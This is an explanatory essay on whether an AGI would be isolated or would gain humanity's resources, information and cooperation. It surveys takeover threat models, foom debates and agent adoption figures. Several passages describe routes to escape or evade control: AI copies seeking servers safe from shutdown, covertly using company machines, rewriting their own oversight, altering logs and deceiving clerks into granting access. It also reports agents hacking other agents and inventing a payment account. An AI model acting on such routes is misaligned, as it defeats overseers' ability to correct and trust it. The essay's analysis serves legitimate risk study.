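# Would an AGI be isolated, or would it have humanity's resources, information and cooperation?

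## What would it mean for an AGI to be isolated?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive work at least as well as a capable human. Cognitive work is work with information, such as writing, programming, planning or negotiating by email. People who worry about AGI have pictured its situation in two ways. In one, a single machine sits in a laboratory, cut off from the world, and its makers decide whether to let it out. In the other, AI systems already answer customers, write software and move money inside thousands of organisations by the time any of them qualifies as AGI. The two pictures lead to different answers about how an AI could gain power and what could stop it.

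The definition of AGI does not settle whether it would be isolated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, sets the bar slightly higher, at human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". Both definitions concern only ability. A system could meet either one whether it was confined to a computer in a locked room or held the passwords to a bank.

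### The basic terms

Developers train an AI model by running it on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run one copy of the model or thousands at once, so isolating "an AGI" could mean isolating one copy or all of them. A laboratory can cut one copy off from the internet while customers use another. If someone publishes or steals the weights, the laboratory no longer decides who runs the model or what they connect it to.

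Some AI systems only answer questions, so they could tell an office manager where to buy printer toner but couldn't order it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. If the manager asks an agent to keep the printer stocked with toner, it can read the stock list, compare prices on three suppliers' websites, order two cartridges on a company card with a limit of 200 euros a month, and file the receipt.

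An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The standard examples don't involve malice. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned an aim that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

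An AI can cause harm without having the wrong goal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), a study from Apollo Research, distinguishes misalignment from "pure malfunction", an error with no unintended goal behind it. An agent that misreads a pack size and orders forty boxes of toner has malfunctioned, and the spending limit on its card determines how large the bill can get. So even someone who doubts that AI will ever have goals of its own has reason to care what it can access.

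The gravest outcomes in this literature are takeover and disempowerment. Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Disempowerment means that people lose effective influence over their future. It can happen without a takeover, for instance if officials and managers come to rely on AI for so many decisions that nobody can overrule it. Bengio and colleagues call that route passive loss of control. They name three conditions for active loss of control. The system must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must tend to use its capabilities that way, and people must have put it somewhere it has, or can get, the access and opportunity to do harm. Isolation is an attempt to remove the third condition, whether or not the first two hold.

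### Three kinds of access

Access means the information, resources and cooperation that an AI can draw on from the world. Information is what the system can learn from its training data, documents people give it, and live sources such as the web. Resources are money, computers and machines. Cooperation is the work, trust and consent of people and institutions. The toner agent needs all three for one small order. Its information is the stock list and the suppliers' prices, its resources are a card and a computer to run on, and it has the cooperation of a bank that honours the card, a supplier willing to ship, and a manager who allowed it to order.

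Policy researchers usually divide the question differently. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances, the technical means by which a system can affect the world, from permissions, the actions that people authorise it to take. A system may be unable to post on a social media site because it has no connection to the site, even if it has permission to publish, or because it lacks that permission, even if it can open the site and read posts. A lack of permission can be the weaker obstacle, because if only a written instruction forbids publishing, the restriction works only as long as the system follows it.

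That scheme suits software better than it suits people. Cooperation should be a separate category because people who cooperate can supply the other kinds of access. They can look up a fact, lend a password, open a bank account or carry a memory stick across a room. Stix and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to allow for the chance that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances and permissions. Money can also provide other kinds of access, since it buys computers and labour.

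An AI's access can also grow or shrink after the AI is switched on. Access is granted when people or institutions give it knowingly, as when the manager issues the card. It is unauthorised when nobody entitled to give it has done so and the AI obtains it anyway, for example by exploiting a flaw in a company's software. Granted access can lead to more access than the person granting it had in mind. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials (passwords and digital keys), which lets it allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Some cases are hard to classify. If an AI deceives a help-desk clerk into resetting a password, someone entitled to give the access gave it, but without knowing what was receiving it, and the log will show an ordinary reset.

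People can also withdraw access. A manager can cancel a payment card, an administrator can revoke a login, and a cloud company can shut off a server. Cancelling a card stops the next payment, but there is no comparable way to take back a document that the system has already read and copied elsewhere.

### Degrees of isolation

Isolating an AI means giving it no network connections and only a few, checked channels to people. Older texts call this "boxing". Containment is broader and means limiting what an AI can affect, either by isolating it beforehand or by withdrawing access afterwards. An AI is useless if its output reaches no one, so every AI in use has some access, and the practical question is how much and what kind.

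| System | Information | Resources | Cooperation | How output becomes action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with no network and one reader | Training data; whatever the reader types in | The computer it runs on | One person | The reader acts on it |
| Chatbot | Training data; users' messages; often web search | The operator's computers | Many users, a conversation at a time | Each user decides |
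| Agent with a browser and a budget | The live web; its user's files and accounts | A capped payment card; some computing power | Websites, banks and suppliers that accept its orders | The agent acts, within its permissions |
| System that runs part of a company | Internal records and messages | A department's budget, software and machines | Staff, customers and contractors who treat its instructions as the company's | The system acts, and staff carry out the rest |

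A machine with no network connection is not completely isolated. If its developers trained it on books and web pages, it has already absorbed much of humanity's written record. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, distinguishes high capability from high autonomy because developers can separate reasoning from execution, so that a very capable system only makes recommendations. But the analysis also notes that people and other software can turn a model's outputs into actions even when the model has no direct access to anything. For example, someone could copy a program from the machine's screen and run it on an office computer, which would give the machine a way into the office's systems.

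A customer-service chatbot talks to many people but has few tools. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with a system that has access to cloud computing, which could start up new computing resources or copy model weights to other machines. A system that runs part of a company combines several kinds of access, especially if the company develops AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI systems that developers use internally, considers it plausible that advanced systems in that position will have computing power, internal information and the means to act on other systems all at once. Unless boundaries are set in advance, they might also be able to read and change their own weights, their training or the mechanisms that oversee them. A system that runs purchasing for a furniture maker has no such access, even if it handles more money.

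A single scale from "isolated" to "connected" would therefore be misleading. An AI research assistant may read every paper in a field but control no money, while a trading program may move millions using only price data. What a system is connected to also matters. Stix and colleagues compare two uses of AI in the same army, one to scan and transliterate archive documents and the other in a targeting system. A fault in the archive system might spoil a catalogue, which is much less serious than a fault in targeting.

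### Two opposed arguments

According to the withholding argument, an AI without society's help is weak. Even a clever person achieves little alone, because what people can do comes mostly from knowledge that others stored up, tools that others made, and institutions that let strangers trade and work together. An AGI would likewise need people to maintain its hardware, honour its payments and act on its advice. People can refuse, so on this view withholding help keeps them safe. Grace (2022) gives a cautious version in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), in which an AI's power depends partly on what people choose to let it do. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor holds a related view. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he claims that even capable systems require human and institutional choices to wield real-world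 power.

According to the profit argument, society will help AI because people gain by doing so. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that can see its user's schedule, browsing history and location, which lets it tailor its help better but increases the risk to privacy and security. Firms face the same tradeoff with more money at stake and with rivals who may accept it first. Bengio and colleagues write that one of the forces shaping deployment is the expectation that adopting AI early will bring a lasting advantage. They add that firms may feel pressure to cut back on safeguards, including limits on access, when these slow them down or cost money.

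Stix and colleagues take this reasoning furthest. They argue that even if people are careful at first, expected economic gain will lead them over time to give AI systems more affordances, more permissions and more sensitive work. They think it implausible that society will avoid a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable AI has, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control once misalignment or a malfunction triggers one.

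That forecast is based on incentives and comes with no probability. Incentives also favor some kinds of access more than others. A firm gains by giving its purchasing agent a card with a spending limit, but not by adding access to payroll. People may rule out some uses however profitable they are. Stix and colleagues themselves would reject AI in direct control of nuclear weapons regardless of the benefits. The profit argument is a strong reason to expect a great many narrow grants of access. Whether those add up to broad power depends on whether one grant leads to the next, and on whether the many copies of a model that hold them could act together.

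The two arguments are also more compatible than they seem. Someone can believe that an AI would be weak without human help and still expect people to help it. That combination is bleak, because people would have a safeguard and not use it. The profit argument counts only against the step from "people can refuse" to "people will refuse". Refusal has to be fairly general to work, because one supplier who turns an AI away achieves little if another supplies it. The withholding argument also has weaknesses unrelated to profit. A sufficiently intelligent system might need far less help than a human does, a possibility that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008. It might also take what it needs without permission.

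### Access as a means of restraint

Access gives an AI power, but it also gives people ways to control it. The toner agent can spend money only because a bank issued a card, so the bank has a record of every payment and the manager can stop the spending with one phone call. Suppliers and cloud companies can enforce contract terms against the firm running the agent. An AI on rented computers depends on whoever rents them out. People would have none of these ways to control a machine that needed nothing from anyone, which is one reason to doubt that less access always means more safety.

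The strength of this hold depends on who keeps the records. Bengio and colleagues report proposals to monitor agents' dealings with outside tools and other agents, so that people can oversee them and reconstruct what went wrong after an incident. In early 2026 researchers were still working out how to collect such records automatically. An agent normally can't tamper with a bank's ledger, but a log on a machine where it can run any code is less reliable because, as Stix and colleagues point out, that permission lets a system act without its overseer's knowledge. *AI Behind Closed Doors* raises the possibility that a system at an AI developer could rewrite its own oversight mechanisms, and such a system could alter the evidence.

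People also come to depend on the system. In the first month, the manager can cancel the card and buy the toner herself. After the system has run the whole purchasing department for three years, the people who knew the suppliers may have left, and switching the system off stops the deliveries.

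## Does power come from intelligence or from society?

The withholding argument works only if most of an AI's power would have to come from people. But introductions to AI risk often start with the argument that humans rule over other animals because they are cleverer, so a machine cleverer than humans would rule over humans. Grace thinks this misreads how humans became powerful.

### Alice and Bob

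Grace compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Intelligence produced much of what Bob can do, but hardly any of it was his own. It came from Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his, who accumulated small discoveries by sharing them.

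Bob also has better ways of working with strangers. He has banks, instant messaging and the internet, while the most coordination in Alice's world is several tribes occasionally meeting to trade.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected real cases of this kind in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which Grace cites as the standard reference, though she says she has not read it. Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations. The explorers were as intelligent as the locals and often had better equipment. But they lacked the locals' inherited knowledge of what to eat, how to prepare it and how to keep warm, and they could not work it out in time.

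A machine with the intelligence of one human and nothing else would be in Alice's position. Grace describes what unaided human intelligence achieves as "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." To match a modern genius, the machine would need what the genius gets from society. That includes information, most of which an AI may get by reading the internet, although people also learn from habits and objects that nobody has fully written down. It also includes permission, since a person's power depends greatly on whether others employ her, pay her, listen to her or elect her president.

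Suppose an AI has full access to humanity's resources, information and cooperation. A worker twice as clever as anyone else can buy more of what is on sale, but she still can't buy a phone twice as good as the best one available. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She argues that someone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons than such a programme is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

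That factor is a headcount, and it probably overstates the gap in thinking, because most of the project's workers built and ran its plants and far fewer worked on the physics. The large share of plant workers also makes the need for labour and equipment look larger, since a better physicist would still have needed the plants.

Grace also allows for fields in which one mind could get far ahead, because few people work on the problem or because the result depends on the best of them. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, humanity as a whole can't either. The first AI to solve a ten would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would have passed all of humanity on that measure.

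AI research may be a field where individual intelligence matters a lot. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* claims that most recent progress in AI came from a few basic insights by a small number of people. If so, a slightly superhuman researcher might make a lot of progress, and each advance could produce a better researcher. But putting those insights into practice required computers that a large industry designed and manufactured, so even this progress depended a good deal on society.

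### Who collects the wages

If most power comes from buying access to what society has already made, an AI would do best to work for a living. Grace sees no more reason for a moderately superhuman AI to build a private stock of technology than for a household to do so today. The AI would sell its inventions, and many others would use them. It could keep its pay, which might add up to real power over a long time.

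Grace then asks who would be paid. People work for wages, but an AI presumably does the work it was trained for without any. Its owners would collect the money. If an AI writes advertisements, the agency that owns it bills the client and the AI's own position stays the same. She notes that the AI might get around this by writing an advertisement that satisfies the client and also slightly promotes some aim of its own.

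A larger gap in the argument is that an AI can control money without owning it. A fund manager can move billions that belong to other people, and an AI that runs a company's purchasing likewise decides how to spend the company's budget. Sending an AI's wages to its owners keeps it from building up a fortune, but does much less to limit an AI whose job is to spend other people's money.

Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored information and at coordinating with one another. If human power comes from those abilities, AI could compete with people even better than a comparison of intelligence would suggest. She therefore uses the argument that power comes from society mainly against a sudden takeover. She thinks AI systems at around human level probably wouldn't destroy the world immediately and would find it harder to gather power than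 people tend to imagine, though they might still take it in the long run.

### Do cleverer people end up in charge?

Everyone in a modern country can draw on roughly the same knowledge. If intelligence gave a decisive advantage there, the cleverest people would be in charge, and Grace finds little sign that they are. She reports that people with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives seem to be only slightly cleverer than the public on average. MENSA, a society for people with very high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

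She also notices that many people who become rich or famous through mental ability, such as novelists and comedians, use it to impress an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, become that rich or famous less often. She concedes that this may only reflect which professions give most of their rewards to a few stars.

One objection is that humans are so alike in ability that comparing them reveals little about a machine far outside their range. Grace answers with the example of chess, where about 2,000 points on the Elo scale of playing strength separate the best players from the worst. An amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random, though those figures are guesses from a question-and-answer site. Human players therefore cover a wide range even when the scale starts at no skill. Computers took from the 1950s until 1997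 to go from amateur level to beating the world champion.

Chess is a doubtful stand-in for general intelligence, because so much of the difference in skill between players comes from practice. And although chess programs climbed slowly through the human range, they kept improving after 1997, and no human can now compete with the best of them.

A more basic limit of the evidence from people is that no genius has ever been able to think a thousand times faster than her colleagues or make ten thousand copies of herself. Grace also points out that elephants don't rule gnats. But humans do have power over elephants, and the dispute is over whether that power comes from better brains or from accumulated culture. Her evidence makes it unlikely that an AI slightly cleverer than the cleverest person would rise to the top for that reason alone, but we can't infer much from it about a system that is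 vastly cleverer, faster or more numerous.

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, replied to Grace in a tweet that ribosomes show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins by linking small molecules in the order that genetic instructions specify. Soares seems to mean that nature already contains molecular factories, so a mind that understood them well enough could design its own, and that humans lack this power only because they haven't worked out how. He doesn't say in the tweet how much of the design such a mind could do by thinking, and how much would need years of laboratory work. Grace expects AI to bring very fast progress where thinking was the main obstacle, and gives medicine as an example of a field where it wasn't.

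Grace had also observed that much of the usual case for AI catastrophe applies to large corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things far beyond any individual, yet people more or less keep them under control. Soares replied that humans can't "stack" into a superintelligent corporation. A thousand employees don't form one mind a thousand times as good, because they misunderstand each other, spend time in meetings and work limited hours. If he is right, companies are a poor guide to what many closely coordinated AI systems could do. His reply also weakens the Manhattan Project comparison, because if people combine so inefficiently, an AI could outdo a hundred thousand of them with much less than a hundred thousand times one person's ability.

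### One project against the world economy

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how far a single AI project could get. Yudkowsky thought one project might pass everyone else before the rest of the world could respond. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the typical version of his scenario, in which a small team with few computers builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent (far better than humans at essentially everything that takes thought) within days, weeks or perhaps months. It does this by recursive self-improvement: the system improves its own design, and the improved version is then better at making the next improvement.

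People in the field call such a jump "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives the example of a rise from one human's capability to a whole civilisation's in hours or days, and gives such scenarios a small probability. In Grace's terms, a single mind would become as capable as a society without having joined one.

Hanson doubted that any project could pull so far ahead. He argued that economic growth has come from many innovations, most of them small, which spread from one firm to another. An AI team would buy most of what it used from outsiders and get many of its ideas from them. Unless it cut itself off, and so had to reinvent all of that, its own advances would spread to others through trade. He therefore expected AI to speed up the world economy as a whole, with many projects growing together.

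The two men disagreed mostly about what holds back improvement in AI. If the limit is a shortage of good researchers, an AI that does research well could remove it without outside help. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky has long stressed that human brains are very inefficient and human institutions even more so, which would leave plenty of room for an AI to do better. But if improvement depends on thousands of separate contributions, including better chips and factories, one project can't speed up all of them.

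François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, took a position close to Hanson's in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that most of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in the tools and knowledge of civilisation, so improving one brain would not set off an explosion. He added that science already improves itself, because its discoveries lead to better instruments and better-trained scientists. Yet he said its progress has stayed roughly steady while its resources have grown, because the remaining problems are harder. Grace writes, more cautiously, that technology already helps to improve technology, so anyone who expects an explosion needs evidence that the new feedback loop will be fast.

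Events since 2008 have fit Hanson's picture better in at least one respect. Large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind today's chatbots, have needed huge amounts of computing power and research labour. Byrnes, who still expects something like Yudkowsky's scenario, admits that most safety researchers now regard it as somewhere between extremely unlikely and already disproved. Still, people did most of the research behind those models, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about what would happen once AI did the research.

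### A superintelligence from a small team

Byrnes also expects a small team and a sudden jump, but his argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He believes that LLMs will never become superintelligent and that researchers will eventually find a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. Its design fits into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet without any change to that design, humans invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the African savannah.

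Several estimates follow, which Byrnes offers as guesses:

- Training a human-level AI of this kind would take about one gaming graphics card, a chip that an ordinary customer can buy, and a couple of weeks.
- Once the approach had produced anything impressive, superintelligence would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on LLMs, has millions of person-years over the same stretch.
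- The step would take at most about two years, and possibly no time at all if one training run passed both levels.
- Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system.

He expects no deployment beforehand. For most of its history, the new approach would be less useful than LLMs, so few customers would want it. The hardware would be too cheap to create pressure for revenue, and engineers would gain more from improving the system than from selling it. A superintelligence might therefore escape onto the internet while the world still looked much as it does now. The profit argument would not yet apply, because nobody would have deployed the system.

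The scenario relies heavily on the brain as proof, but the brain proves less than Byrnes needs. Alice had the same kind of brain as Bob, and it could lead to rockets only after many thousands of years and billions of people learning from one another. Grace suggests that some of the small changes separating humans from other apes may have helped with communication, which would make even the comparison with chimpanzees partly about society. One of Byrnes's own examples has the same problem. He notes that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but that language arose among deaf children whom new schools had brought together, so a community created it.

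The superintelligence Byrnes describes is itself a society, though it could fit into a data centre. He compares it to a million copies of von Neumann, each larger and much faster than the original, who can read one another's thoughts. It would also draw on human society, because it would learn from human writing. Byrnes says that if the copies knew nothing about cryptocurrency, they would spend a day reading about it and become experts. He also expects them to exploit opportunities people had left open, such as poorly secured chips, untaken profits and people unprotected against manipulation. So even an AGI that began in isolation would gain much of its power from access it obtained later.

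His figures for hardware and research time are the weakest part. In the essay, he doesn't defend his estimate of one graphics card, and he introduces the 0 to 30 person-years with "I dunno". No one can test either number until the algorithm exists. If the algorithm needed a large data centre, few groups could build it, and the pressure to earn their money back would make them much more likely to deploy it early.

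### How many copies could there be?

Grace expects society-level achievements only from what she calls a "society-scale entity". *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes how one might arise without superintelligence. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will have enough hardware to run many copies of it at once.

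He takes two numbers from a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. Computing work is measured here in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ of them and that one copy, working at human level, uses 10¹⁴ per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the total running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

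10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years of work by one copy. If training lasted a year, the same machines could then run about 317 million copies for a year, which Karnofsky rounds to "several hundred million". That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people.

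If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, or the training run took a tenth as much, the number of copies would fall to about 32 million. Karnofsky chose numbers for an early arrival, around 2036, and says that Cotra's central estimates would give more copies. However, he assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. He also treats the AI as one system from one enormous training run, which he calls a simplification. But even if his estimate is a hundred times too high, there would be around three million copies, more than the number of people in the entire US military.

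The number of copies could then grow, because each could do any job that a person can do remotely at a computer. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Byrnes gets a similar number from a different argument. He expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs as soon as anyone knows how to build one.

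Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity, who want to bring down our civilisation but can act only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about the same number of AIs for the same reason. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would share this goal and work together.

If the calculation's assumptions hold, Grace's objection about one clever mind in a world of billions doesn't apply, because there would be 317 million of them. She treats the amount of new mental work as an open empirical question, and accepts that AIs with the combined ability of a million civilisations could probably take over. But she also asks how much of that work would serve the AIs' own aims, which can't be worked out from the number of copies. For example, millions of copies that process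 insurance claims for their owners mostly give more power to the owners.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once. Karnofsky's figure is roughly ten thousand times larger. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each of his copies can do a skilled person's whole job, while an agent may only check a file for errors and stop.

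Unlike people, copies of one model begin with the same knowledge and the same blind spots, so a mistake from training can turn up in every copy. Bob benefits from a society in which the plumber and the surgeon know different things. Copies could specialise by reading different documents, and their similarity might help them cooperate, as Grace expects of AI in general. Karnofsky says little about how they would coordinate, except to suggest that they could open email accounts and write to each other. It would be harder for millions of copies to do this secretly while people monitor them. More copies alone also wouldn't speed up a chemical reaction or replace a worn-out power station.

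The comparison with another planet leaves out who owns the equipment. The people on that planet would have their own computers and electricity, beyond our reach, while the copies would run on the machines of a company that could switch them off. Karnofsky considers this and expects a large population of AIs to find servers safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent the servers for them, which would leave them dependent on human help. They might also use the company's own machines while appearing to do ordinary work, which would work only until someone noticed.

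## How much access do AI systems already have?

Grace counts permission among the sources of a person's power, and by late 2026 people had given AI systems a good deal of it. These systems are not AGIs, but their permissions are a fair guide to what an AGI would start with, because its developer will probably sell it to customers who have already connected their files, tools and payment cards to an earlier model.

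### What people let agents do

Many users got agents through products they already had. Mint's *Growing up agentic* (2026), a newspaper column favorable to agents, describes how agent features appeared in browsers, email, office programs and search engines before people could think of opting out. These agents answer mail, plan trips, restock supplies and shop. Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter*, an opinion piece hostile to the industry, complains that AI companies press customers to hand over passwords, bank details and control of their homes. Neither piece offers numbers, but both describe much the same permissions.

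Companies also let agents change their software. In April 2026 Addy Osmani of Google posted that the company's programmers had access to custom models, command-line tools (which let an agent run programs on a computer) and "orchestrators", which assign work to several agents at once (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

Accidents are also evidence of what AI agents can access, because an agent can usually only break what it can reach. Jackson (2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND titled *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, collects news reports of agents that wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and hacked other agents in the same firm. The hacking cases are weaker evidence of what access companies grant, since an agent that breaks in may be going beyond what anyone allowed.

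Companies rarely publish a full list of an agent's permissions. Anthropic did so for Project Vend, an experiment in 2025 in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, helped to run it. The agent could:

- search the web for products and suppliers
- decide what to stock and change prices in the checkout system
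- write to customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the office messaging service
- keep notes on its cash balance and plans
- ask Andon Labs by email to restock the shelves, and write to "wholesalers"

The agent's email tool could not reach the outside world. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its staff did all the physical work, such as carrying the goods. The agent had wide discretion over a tiny business, which lost money. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and for a while it told them to pay into an account it had made up. This is a small and early case, but the agent had resources, information and cooperation, and mainly its small budget and the closed email system limited the damage.

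### How many people and firms use AI

The best-known figures measure different things. OpenAI reports how many people use ChatGPT. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks what Americans say about their own use. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed the survey's results in August 2026. For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey asked about "scaling" agents, which roughly means using them beyond a trial. Jackson cites a survey by Deloitte, another consulting firm, that covers only companies already using AI. The figures from Google and Anthropic are about their own programmers.

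| What was measured | Figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People using ChatGPT each week | More than 800 million (October 2025) | Whether they connected it to anything |
| Americans who say they use generative AI | 62% (May 2026) | How much they use it; AI built into other products |
| US firms using AI | 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier (reported August 2026) | What the AI may do |
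| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling agents | 40%, up from 27% a year earlier (August 2026) | How many agents, and with what permissions |
| AI-using firms that use agents at least moderately | Almost a quarter (2026) | Firms that use no AI |
| Google engineers using coding agents each week | More than 40,000 (April 2026) | How much of the code agents write |
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | More than 80% (May 2026) | How closely people check it |

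None of these figures measures what AI systems are permitted to do. Someone who only asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe is among the 800 million, but has given it nothing except a question. The Census figure counts a firm that lets an agent pay invoices the same as a firm that uses AI to draft its newsletter.

The two figures about programming come from companies with a stake in them. Osmani was answering a critic who had called Google's use of AI mediocre, and the critic stood by the charge. Anthropic sells the tool it says writes its code. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites Anthropic's figure as a sign that AI may be close to improving itself without human supervision. But "merged" only means the code went into the company's shared software, and we can't tell from the percentage who chose the task or approved the result.

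Only one in five firms in Deloitte's survey said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. That is slightly below the share using agents at least moderately, and the two groups may not be the same firms. So many companies have probably given agents access before deciding who supervises them.

### Governments and armed forces

Governments are adopting the same products. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that uses of generative AI at the agencies it examined rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In August 2025 the federal government's purchasing agency announced that OpenAI would offer any federal agency a year of ChatGPT for one dollar. The price suggests that OpenAI valued having agencies use its product more than the first year's revenue.

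In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies to develop agents for a range of its missions. In December 2025, it gave about three million military and civilian staff and contractors access to GenAI.mil, a platform that began with Google's Gemini model. *AI #195*, a weekly news summary by the blogger Zvi, lists a more recent partnership between OpenAI and NATO. These announcements show that armed forces have bought agents, but they don't disclose which agents have the most important permissions, those to send an order or select a target.

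Military plans for automation have also often fallen behind schedule. According to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014), Congress told the US armed forces in 2000 to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The army came nowhere near the vehicle target because driving across rough ground under fire turned out to be hard to automate. An AI office assistant is easier to deploy because it needs only a login.

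### Why people give access

Sotala and Yampolskiy expected most of the pressure to automate to come from the cost of labour. Once a machine does a task nearly as well as an employee, buying and running it may cost less than the employee's salary, and it can work longer hours. They also expected AGI to strengthen this incentive, because ordinary automation would leave the tasks that need flexibility. Like Stix and colleagues, they thought people would hand over more and more of the decisions.

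Checking an agent's work also costs money, and a person who must approve every action soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but users can approve whole classes of action in advance or turn off the requests. Programmers who have approved the same harmless command many times have a reason to do this, but a different command might then run without anyone checking it.

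People might release an AI for other reasons as well. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, objects that many stories about AI assume developers who want to keep it confined. He lists five reasons why its makers might let it go, or even put it in charge of a corporation:

- **Profit or competition.** A firm gives its AI more freedom because a rival has done so or soon will.
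- **Crime or terrorism.** Someone wants the damage that an unrestrained system could do.
- **Ethics or philosophy.** Someone believes that confining such a mind is wrong.
- **Confidence.** The developers think the AI is too weak to do harm, or that its values are good.
- **Desperation.** Someone close to death, for example, hopes that a freed AI could save them.

Profit explains nearly all of the adoption described above, usually together with confidence in the system, since few managers would connect an agent to the company's accounts if they expected it to steal. A single person who controls a capable system could act on the other reasons, so they matter more if many people can get the weights and very little if three laboratories hold them securely. Sotala does not estimate how likely any of the five reasons is.

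He also describes a confined AI that effectively runs a corporation, although officially it only gives advice. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. An audit of the system's permissions would find that it could send text to a few executives, but would miss most of its influence.

Competition doesn't always reward the firm that gives its AI the most freedom. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. They think poor safety records contributed to both failures. But a crash on a public street is hard to hide, and a regulator can take away a licence to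 drive. If an AI agent exposes a company's email without anyone noticing, the company may lose no money for months, so the market pressure to be cautious is weaker.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will gain power slowly. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. Their argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. More capability could lead to more power, which could lead to a loss of control. They accept that capability may rise without limit, but want to stop it from turning into power. They write that people who expect superintelligence have largely given up on preventing that and rely on giving powerful systems the right goals.

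They have several reasons for expecting slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. Of about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because people find complex models hard to test and understand. They also cite a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made.

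Organisations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until owners rearranged them around production lines. Much of the knowledge within a firm is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

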